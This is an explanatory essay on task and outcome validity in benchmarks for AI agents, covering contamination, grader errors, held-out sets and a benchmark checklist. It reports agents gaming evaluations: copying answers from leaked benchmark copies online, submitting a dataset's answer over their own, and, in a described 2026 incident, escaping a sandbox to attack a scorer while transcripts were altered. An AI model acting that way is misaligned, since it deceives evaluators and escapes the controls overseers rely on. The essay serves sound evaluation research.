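# Task validity and outcome validity in benchmarks for AI agents

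## What an agent benchmark claims, and the two conditions its score depends on

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on an environment such as a code repository, a website or an airline's booking system. An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring agents, together with an environment, tools and a grader. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and customers consult them when choosing a product.

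A score of 70% means that the grader passed seven in ten attempts. People read this as evidence of an ability, for instance that the agent can repair most ordinary software bugs. That inference can be wrong because of flaws in the tasks or in the grading.

### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a small calendar library, code that other programs use to work with dates, returns the wrong weekday after 29 February in leap years. A benchmark designer can turn this bug into a task by writing an instruction to repair the weekday function and deciding what counts as a repair. The environment is an isolated machine with a copy of the library from before its maintainers fixed the bug. The tools let the agent search the files, edit them and run programs. After dozens of steps the agent stops, and the changed files are its final result. The grader turns that result into a pass, a fail or a score. Here,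 the grader is a program that runs the weekday function on a list of dates and compares the answers with the right ones. Other benchmarks use a second AI model or a person as the grader.

The agent will usually also announce that it has fixed the bug, and the designer has to distinguish the announcement from the fix. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, actions and observations, may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that a model acts as an agent only through a harness, the software that carries out its tool calls and returns the results, so a score measures the model and the harness together.

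In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define agentic benchmarks as those whose tasks require multistep reasoning or the execution of commands. Of 78 benchmarks that leading AI developers had used or that had won academic awards, they classed 25 as agentic. The definition is broad enough to include some collections of mathematics problems, but it excludes fact quizzes and short programming exercises.

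### From ability to success to a pass

Zhu and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an agent with the relevant ability solves the task, and the grader then gives it a pass. A reader of the score infers success from the pass and ability from the success, so they require each link to hold in both directions. *Task validity* is the condition that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* is the condition that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Both are harder to secure for agents than for models that answer questions, because the designer has to build a working environment as well as write an instruction, and the grader has to judge code, file changes or free text, which seldom match an answer key word for word.

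An "if and only if" statement makes two claims, either of which can be false. That gives four possible faults, shown with invented examples from the calendar library.

| Fault | What breaks | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Task validity: success without the ability | The corrected file is still in a backup folder, and the agent copies it | Raises it |
| Impossible task | Task validity: the ability without success | The repair needs a package that the isolated machine cannot download | Lowers it |
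| False pass | Outcome validity: a pass without success | The grader's list of dates contains no leap years, so the faulty code passes | Raises it |
| False fail | Outcome validity: success without a pass | The repair is right, but the grader looks for a function name that the instruction never mentioned | Lowers it |

Faults that raise a score can hide faults that lower it. For example, an agent might have the skills needed for 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Ten of those 60 are faulty and can't be completed, so it succeeds at 50. It also passes five of the other 40 by taking shortcuts, which brings the total to 55. The grader then fails five of the 50 real successes and passes ten of the 35 tasks the agent failed because it lacked the skills. The agent's final score of 60 matches its ability, but 30 of the 100 individual results are wrong. Another agent with the same ability that didn't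 take the shortcuts would score 55.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, models such losses as multiplying from stage to stage. A benchmark that lost 30% of its valid signal in generating tasks, 20% in simulating users and 25% in grading would keep at most 42% of it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic bound, not a theorem. Readers could not infer the loss from a score, as the example of the lucky 60 shows.

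Contamination damages task validity by giving the agent a shortcut, and it takes two forms. In *training contamination*, benchmark tasks or solutions were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, that memorised fragments and closely related material can do the same damage. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the solution during the test, either online or in leftover files. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguish this from *grader gaming*, in which the agent gets a false pass by producing a result that scores well without doing the intended task.

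An agent that looks up the published repair may have broken no rule in its instructions. For measurement this makes no difference. The centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes the evaluator's intent as the standard and leaves aside whether the model understood it. What does matter is whether the agent used the opening. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, point out that an exposed file does not invalidate an attempt in which the agent never uses it. Where the agent does take a shortcut, they measure the inflation as

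G = S_exploit − S_intended,

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Their own condition, "protocol validity", is that the ability must stay necessary for success. That rules out shortcuts and false passes, but it would let through a benchmark full of impossible tasks.

### What counts as success

Testing either condition requires a definition of success. Suppose the agent corrects the weekdays but breaks the library's week numbers in the process. A grader that checks only weekdays would pass the agent. That pass is correct if success means correct weekdays, but false if success means a library that works.

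The definition of success also determines which condition a flaw breaks. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an airline's rules forbid, and an agent that does nothing passes those tasks. If success means leaving the booking database unchanged, the idle agent succeeds without understanding the rules, which is a failure of task validity. If success means recognising the forbidden request and declining it, the idle agent fails but the grader passes it, which is a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues use the case in their introduction to illustrate broken task validity, but later list it under their outcome checks. The score table on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and half marks for outcome validity, while Caban classifies the same flaw under task validity. The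 flaw is equally bad either way, but any count of benchmarks that "fail task validity" depends on how such flaws are classified.

Anthropic suggests judging a definition by whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on an attempt. Even a clear definition can miss a good solution. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

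### Ability as a probability

Taken literally, task validity could hardly hold for a real agent. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a capable agent will sometimes fail, and a single such failure would violate the requirement that an agent succeeds if it has the capability.

An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. They measure consistency on a single task as (2p − 1)², where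 p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task, across four tasks, finished in some runs but not in others.

Results on single tasks vary more between runs than averages do. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran 108 professional tasks five times with each of five agent configurations. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks did not stay within one band of pass, partial credit or fail. The paper uses the phrase "luck recorded as competence" for a pass that holds in only one of five runs.

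The condition therefore needs restating in terms of p, now meaning the agent's underlying probability of success on the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, counts a problem as within a model's ability when the probability of success is at least a threshold δ, and as effectively impossible when it is below a tiny bound ε. Applying this to agents, we can call a task valid if agents with the ability succeed with probability at least δ and agents without it succeed with probability at most ε. How high to set δ depends on how the agent will be used. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That reliability may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose user can try again, but it is poor for an agent that issues refunds.

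Outcome validity needs less repair, because each finished attempt either met the definition of success or did not. The grader can still err, though. Let f be the share of successful attempts that it fails and g the share of unsuccessful attempts that it passes. The expected pass rate on the task is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

With p = 0.5, f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the agent solves the task half the time and passes 55% of the time. An agent that never succeeds scores g, and an agent that always succeeds scores 1 − f. With these error rates fixed, false passes therefore raise the scores of weak agents most, and false fails lower the scores of strong agents most. This is why evaluators often run a *trivial agent*, a program without the ability being tested, to expose false passes, and an *oracle solver*, a reference program that solves every task, to expose false fails. Each check can miss errors,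 because the trivial agent fails in only one way and the oracle solver succeeds in only one way.

A pass rate of zero is ambiguous. Anthropic advises that when the strongest models pass none of 100 attempts, the task is most often broken. But *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) argues that a missing ability can produce the same zero as a vague instruction or an unreliable environment, and that the pass rate alone cannot show which is the cause. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about the ability from a source other than the task's pass rate.

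### The older question of construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this difficulty. They call a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, a *construct*, and they infer it from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses teacher effectiveness, which many US school districts infer from changes in pupils' test scores. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure that swings like this lacks *reliability*, meaning that it does not give similar results when the thing measured has not changed. Even a reliable score would lack *construct validity* if it did not reflect teacher effectiveness.

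Bean and colleagues apply the question to language models by breaking a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. Task validity concerns the link between phenomenon and task, and outcome validity concerns the link between task and metric. Zhu and colleagues in effect take these two links from older work on validity and state them more strictly than a psychologist would. They treat each link as an equivalence, which either holds or doesn't, whereas Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree. Thresholds and error rates bring the two views closer together.

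The older tradition also uses evidence from outside the task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this approach to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work. Scores on different tests of one ability should agree, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others. If scores on a bug-repair benchmark rose with an agent's knowledge of famous code repositories but hardly at all with its scores on other repair tests, one would suspect training contamination. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any support for construct validity.

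When designers do argue that their benchmark meets these conditions, the argument can be weak. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific data analysis and visualisation, adopts both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions by name. It supports outcome validity by comparing an AI grader's judgements with those of people, which is the right kind of evidence. For task validity, it relies on a taxonomy of abilities and labels linking each task to it. But a label records what the designer meant to test, and a correctly labelled task can still contain a shortcut.

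### Valid tasks, poor sample

A score can mislead even when both conditions hold for every task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model that works through the problems has solved them, and numerical answers are simple to check, but the score would not predict performance on larger numbers, which language models struggled with at the time of the review.

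A benchmark could have 200 repair tasks with no shortcuts and a perfect grader, yet include only one-line faults in small, well-documented Python libraries. An agent that scores 95% on it can repair such faults, but a bank learns little from the score about whether the agent could trace an error through a dozen files of undocumented COBOL. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which concerns benchmarks for tool-using agents, therefore treats coverage as separate from validity and judges it by whether the tasks require structurally different sequences of tools. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their items exclusively from datasets that were conveniently available.

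The one-line tasks can satisfy task validity even though an agent can solve them without a general ability to repair bugs. No single bug exercises everything that "repairing bugs" covers, so no task would pass if each had to test the general ability. It is more useful to hold each task to the narrow ability it exercises, and to ask separately whether those narrow abilities add up to the one in the benchmark's name. Zhu and colleagues address that second question in the reporting section of their checklist, where they ask designers to specify the ability they are measuring and to argue for construct validity.

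## How question-answering tests are checked, and why those checks fall short for agents

In a static question-answering test, a model answers a fixed list of questions without tools or actions, and its answers are compared with a key. Researchers rely on five main checks for these tests. They audit the key for errors, look for questions that a model can answer from part of the input, search training data for copies of the test, put answers into a standard form before comparing them with the key, and calculate the score that guessing would earn. All five depend on a format in which every model gets the same input, gives a short answer, changes nothing in the world and has no access to the grader. Agents can break every one of these assumptions, though most of the checks can still be used in some altered form.

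### Auditing the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. To estimate how common such errors are, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a statistical method in 2021 to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then asked people to review them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers now audit language-model tests in the same way. Gema and colleagues re-examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained errors. More than half of the virology questions they analysed contained errors.

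Such an audit covers the question and the answer key, which are nearly all there is to check in a static test. In the calendar-library task, an auditor could confirm that the reference repair is right and still miss that the isolated machine lacks a package the repair needs. An agent task has to be audited at every step from the starting files to the passing grade, and running an oracle solver does this. Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying one with the benchmark. If the solver fails, the fault is in the environment, the reference solution or the grader, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

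An automatic solver is harder to maintain for tasks on the open web, where pages move and disappear. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of difficult search questions, relied on human verifiers instead. Question writers recorded every page they visited, and verifiers retraced those pages to confirm that the answer met every condition in the question. Several language models then proposed other answers, and the verifiers checked by hand whether any of those also met the conditions.

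### Partial-input baselines

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues examined datasets that test whether a model can compare two sentences and decide if the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence still chose the right label for about 67% of one dataset, SNLI, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. It could do this without comparing the sentences because the people who wrote them had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

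Evaluators still use the method. Balepur and colleagues (2024) gave language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

To run this check, a designer must be able to list the parts of the input and remove one, but an agent collects most of its input as it works. Hiding the instruction leaves the agent with nothing to do, though removing its tools can be informative. If a task tests web search, an agent should not pass it with search switched off, which evaluators call a *closed-book* run. But many shortcuts for agents come from things nobody intended to supply, like the backup folder in the calendar task, and a designer can't remove something without knowing it is there.

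### Text overlap and canary strings

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it looked for test items that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, and compared the model's scores with and without them. Outsiders usually don't have the training data, so they search for the test on the web. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for six multiple-choice tests, using a search engine and the public web archive Common Crawl, for about $900. Models generally scored much higher on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. The method cannot detect copies in private training data, and search engines limit the length of queries, which rules out tests with long passages.

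Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested for contamination without matching text. They used the training cutoffs of GPT models as a natural experiment and showed that pass rates on programming and mathematics problems were related to the problems' release dates and their popularity on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Exact search is still used for openly published training corpora, for instance in Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which also accepts new benchmarks from the public. For closed models, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that probing from outside cannot establish that the training data and the benchmark did not overlap, so the overlap should often be reported as "unknown".

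A *canary string* is a unique run of characters that publishers put in a test's files so that model developers can find the files and exclude them from training. The practice spread with BIG-bench, a large collaborative test from 2022. It works only if everyone who copies the data also copies the string. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that third parties had removed the string from some online copies of two well-known tests.

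Even a perfect filter would protect only the training data, and an agent can also find solutions while it works on a task. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this solution contamination can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Overlap searches are still useful, but evaluators have to run them on the pages and files that the agent opened. Keeping the questions private is also not enough if the environment contains the solution, so evaluators have to hold out the whole task, including its files and everything the agent can reach from them.

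### Normalising answers

The answers in SQuAD, a reading test that Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016, are short phrases from Wikipedia articles. Its grading program ignores capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", so that "the Eiffel Tower." matches "Eiffel Tower". This process, called *normalisation*, still fails on answers that vary only slightly more. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which hidden assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Many graders now use a language model to compare answers. Han and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

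Normalisation works only if right answers differ in trivial ways, but two correct repairs of the weekday function might share almost no code. Here the grader has to compare effects, by running the code or inspecting the database, and then decide which differences are harmless. Normalisation can still help when the agent finishes with a short answer, but that answer may be inside a paragraph. A program that searches for "Tuesday" would pass an agent that wrote "it can't have been a Tuesday".

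An agent's answer also depends on instructions that the benchmark's designer may never have seen. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the benchmark called for the agent to abstain, but the harness encouraged it to return as much context as possible. Cleaning up the final text can't resolve such a conflict.

### Chance baselines

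On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*k*. Exam boards have long allowed for this. Until 2016 the SAT, the US college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question, which made the expected gain from guessing 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. AI researchers usually report the chance score alongside the results instead. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the largest GPT-3 model reached about 44%. To compare tests with different numbers of options, one can rescale a score *s* using the chance score *c*:

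(s − c) / (1 − c).

A score of 40% becomes 0.20 on a test with four options and 0.33 on a test with ten.

A repair task has no list of options to guess from. Setting *c* to zero can still be badly wrong, as the idle agent on τ-bench showed, even though an agent typing random commands would almost never fix the bug. Evaluators have to measure the baseline by running several trivial agents through the real grader, because an agent that does nothing, one that submits an empty file and one that lists every plausible answer may get very different scores. The highest of these scores is the best available estimate of *c*, but some other agent without the ability might score higher.

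### The benchmark as a protocol

Shao and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine the whole process that leads from the task to the score. They call it the benchmark's *protocol* and write it as

P = {E, I, S, V}.

E is the *environment* in which the agent acts. I is the *information flow*, or what the agent can learn and how. S is the *scoring function*, which assigns credit. V is the *verification mechanism*, which provides evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim about its ability. In the calendar task, S runs the repaired function on a list of dates, while V might be a reviewer who reads the transcript to see whether the agent opened the backup folder. Without V, the score could be misleading even if S worked perfectly. In a static test, E is almost empty and I is little more than the text of the question, so checking where the questions came from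 covers much of V.

They also describe five stages of benchmark design. Each stage lets a benchmark measure more, but also creates new ways to pass without the intended ability. The stages aren't strictly chronological, and one benchmark can combine several.

| Stage | What it adds | New risk to the score | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Repeatable comparisons between models | The model memorises or finds the answers | Tracing where the items came from |
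| Emulator | Scripted interaction and open-ended behaviour | The model steers the judge or the simulator | Calibrating the judge |
| Sandbox | A controlled environment with tools and feedback | The agent infers how the tasks were generated | Randomising hidden mechanisms |
| Container | Working copies of repositories and systems | The agent reaches grading files or state it can change | Isolating state and validating submissions |
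| Live or adaptive evaluation | Changing tasks and evaluator feedback | Repeated feedback reveals the answer | Repeating the audit continually |

Older risks persist in the later stages. A container benchmark built from public bug reports has the same problem as a fixed dataset, because the fixes are public too. Checks can also become outdated, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed, so Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the agents change.

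Isolation can fail as well. Angulo and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into third-party systems. OpenAI first reported that the breach reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scorer. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, so evaluators could not rely on them to establish what had happened. This was a single event, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, and it cannot be used to estimate how often such breaches occur. It does show that the designers of an agentic benchmark have to build and monitor the separation between model and grader, which a static test has by default.

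### Short questions for an agent with a browser

GAIA and BrowseComp look much like static tests, because both ask fixed questions with short answers and compare the answers with a key. GAIA, which Mialon and colleagues released in 2023, has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, and many of the questions require browsing or reading files. In the original study, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers typically started from a fact and worked backwards to a set of clues.

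Auditing the key and normalising the answers work reasonably well here, but the partial-input check gives a more troubling result. *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book runs of six models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE and GAIA. Pass@4, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of four attempts, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, so every model correctly answered at least a fifth of the GAIA questions without any tools.

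On BrowseComp, the model MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. Their final scores are close, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depended far more on searching. That difference may not matter to someone choosing a general assistant, but if BrowseComp measures the ability to find things on the web, answering from memory is a shortcut.

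A second experiment kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average pass@4 fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models working from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses. That may be so, but the remaining documents included "hard negatives", which can easily mislead a searcher, so the test also measures how well an agent copes with them. The study's transcripts lend the interpretation some support. More than half of the search queries began from ideas in the model's own reasoning, although a good human researcher also starts with hunches. The stronger evidence is that when agents did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

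LiveBrowseComp is designed to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model tested scored below 2% without tools. With search, models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. People needed about the same effort on both benchmarks, so the new questions are unlikely to be simply harder. Much of the BrowseComp performance attributed to search therefore seems to come from knowledge the models already had.

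### Answers found during search

A closed-book run can't detect when an agent that doesn't know the answer finds the answer key online. HLE's questions and key, for example, were suitable for a model with no internet access. They stayed the same when developers gave their models search tools, but by then the models could reach copies of the exam online.

Han and colleagues measured how often this happened with three search agents from Perplexity. They used HLE, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA, a graduate-level science test that they ran four times. They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if the sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The rates were about 3.4% on HLE, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. In one transcript, the agent compared its own answer with the one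 in the dataset and submitted the dataset's. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* mentions browsing agents that remarked that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied from it.

The Scale AI team reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked to check whether those questions were simply easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. They made up little more than 3% of HLE, so the effect on the overall score was at most about half a point, but Han and colleagues note that a one-point change can alter the ranking on HLE.

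The full effect could be larger, because their detector recognised only Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when they limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Later pages had evidently raised scores, although some of them may have offered legitimate information, and the date filter was unreliable for pages without dates. The leak also depended on the search tool, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

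In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six medical tests and examined the pages it retrieved. They separated search results that only pointed towards a benchmark from those that contained the question and those that contained both the question and the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, a test from Indian medical entrance exams, it found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, its accuracy was lower on questions where the search results pointed towards a benchmark, perhaps because it searched more when a question was hard. A web address that points towards a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a score is inflated.

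Even explicit leaks don't necessarily inflate scores. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search, so the leaks had little room to raise its score, which was 99% with search.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, and its accuracy on questions where no search result pointed towards a benchmark, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most. The rest of the gap may reflect one group of questions being harder than the other. The Scale AI study avoids this problem by repeating the same questions with the leak blocked.

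The Scale AI team had recommended BrowseComp as a better test for search agents because it was built to measure information-seeking, but it turned out to be vulnerable too. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and corrected it in March, after an improved detection process found BrowseComp answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic had tested the model both as a single agent and as a coordinating agent that delegated research to other agents.

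For the multi-agent version, the new process flagged 11 answers. Anthropic updated its list of blocked sites and reran those questions with the leaks removed. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent version, the new process flagged three answers that the original process had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

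Both scores fell by 0.24 points, but rerunning a question estimates what the agent can do without the leak, while marking it wrong assumes the agent would have failed. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have fallen by 0.87 points. A single rerun is also a noisy estimate.

For HLE, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, used another Claude model to review every transcript, checked the flagged cases by hand and marked the answers in confirmed cases wrong. Here too, a later version of the process found three more cases, so the number of leaks an evaluator finds is only a minimum.

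### Held-out sets

Machine learning researchers traditionally guard against shortcuts with a held-out set, a group of test items that developers never see. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agentic benchmarks need one even more than static tests do. Many agentic benchmarks contain only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the agent's program, which could in principle score 100% using a lookup table.

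What designers should hold out depends on how general they want the agent to be. Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 benchmarks by how general an agent each seemed designed to test, and counted how many had a suitable held-out set.

| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
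| Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a qualifying held-out set, counting those whose designers had only said they intended to create one. Seven had no held-out set and no sign of plans for one.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, which was then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks. For example, STeP opened a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this suited the developers' aim of building procedures for tasks known in advance. But a company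 choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would have been misled, because the procedures would be useless on an unfamiliar site.

Evidence on whether practice has changed is mixed. CAISI now includes private tasks in its own version of one cybersecurity benchmark, and LiveBrowseComp was built around new questions. However, LiveBrowseComp is available on Hugging Face, where the Scale AI team found the leaked copies of other tests, so later agents may find it when they search. Developers have also continued to tailor agents to WebArena. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0% with general-purpose prompts, and that many of the top systems used prompts written for the individual websites. The two multi-agent systems it listed above Claude scored 71.6% and 74.3%.

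A private test set would not solve every problem either. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that holding out the test prevents only the first:

- *Direct*: the test items were in the training data.
- *Derivative*: the source material was in the training data, such as the published case reports behind a private medical test.
- *Temporal*: the model's training data includes the outcome that a question asks it to predict.
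- *Distributional*: the items are new, but follow a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- *Acquired*: solution contamination.

The claim is a little too strong, since the Hugging Face leaks came from copies of published tests, and keeping those tests private would have prevented them. But privacy would not stop an agent from finding the original source of a question, or a solution left in the environment.

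Who has to prevent shortcuts depends on whether they are written into the agent or come from answers it finds during a test. Kapoor and colleagues assigned the job to benchmark developers, arguing that designing one sound benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent. That makes sense for procedures written into an agent, because held-out tasks would expose them. But developers can't know whether a later evaluator will allow internet access or what the agent will find. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the test to report contamination separately for each run, and they allow "unknown" as an entry.

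Few evaluators do anything like this yet. Two outside coders applied the five categories to 41 documents (21 released by seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers). They found that none addressed all five kinds of contamination, and only 13% reported how much effort and computing the evaluators had spent on getting the best result from the model. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied (median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

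## The Agentic Benchmark Checklist: its items, its scores and its rules for reporting

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is meant to give designers of agent benchmarks a list of concrete things to check, like the lists that designers of question-answering tests already have. Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2025 and later published it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Of its 43 items, 10 concern task validity, 20 concern outcome validity, and 13 concern what designers should tell readers, especially about flaws they could not remove. A benchmark earns one point for each item it satisfies.

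### Building the list

Zhu and colleagues first collected the benchmarks that AI companies cite when they launch a model. They read release posts, technical reports and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, covering January 2024 to March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won awards at academic venues. This gave them the 78 benchmarks mentioned earlier, 25 of them agentic. Their table of agentic benchmarks lists only 17, and they don't explain why the other eight are missing. They picked ten open-source benchmarks from the 17 to assess closely, favouring popular ones and aiming for a range of abilities and grading methods.

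The checklist's items came from four sources. Some are based on the team's own experience of building benchmarks. Others follow good practice, such as confirming that every task can be solved, as in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Others are based on known failures, such as the one in τ-bench that led to the advice to report a trivial agent's score. The rest come from fields that had used a grading technique long before AI researchers adopted it. For example, the item on tests that give different results from run to run is based on a survey of such tests in software engineering.

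The scores can't serve as an independent test of the checklist, because some benchmarks were bound to fail items that their own flaws had suggested. τ-bench inspired the item on trivial agents and then lost the point for it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, helped inspire the item on keeping agents away from the answers and lost that point too. Using the checklist on a benchmark outside the ten is a fairer test. The team did this with CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points, although several team members had also built CVE-Bench.

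### Ten items on the task

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the online version of the checklist, gives the wording of every item. Three of the task items concern tools. The designer should state the version of each tool, keep any outside service the agent needs available, and have the evaluation stop or handle the error if a service goes down. These items mostly help prevent impossible tasks. In the calendar example, a capable agent would fail if it wrote a correct repair for a newer version of Python than the one on the isolated machine, or if a package server started refusing requests halfway through the evaluation.

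Three more items concern the environment. Each run should start clean, the agent should have no access to the right answers, and the setup should not change over time, which rules out live websites. A leftover file from an earlier run can give the next agent a shortcut, and so can the backup folder in the calendar task. If the setup changes, a task can become impossible, and two agents tested six months apart may face different tasks.

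The last four items concern the implementation. Three require verified reference answers, confirmation that each task is solvable, and an oracle solver. The other requires that the implementation have no weaknesses that would let an agent pass without doing the task. A designer can confirm that the instruction names a Python version, but can only report that no such weakness has been found. Zhu and colleagues give that reason for awarding the point to eight of the ten benchmarks.

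They do suggest looking for such weaknesses by running a pilot and examining the odd results. If agents keep failing tasks that ought to be easy, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on tasks that ought to be hard, there may be a shortcut. This method requires an estimate of each task's difficulty that doesn't come from agents' scores.

### Twenty items on the grader

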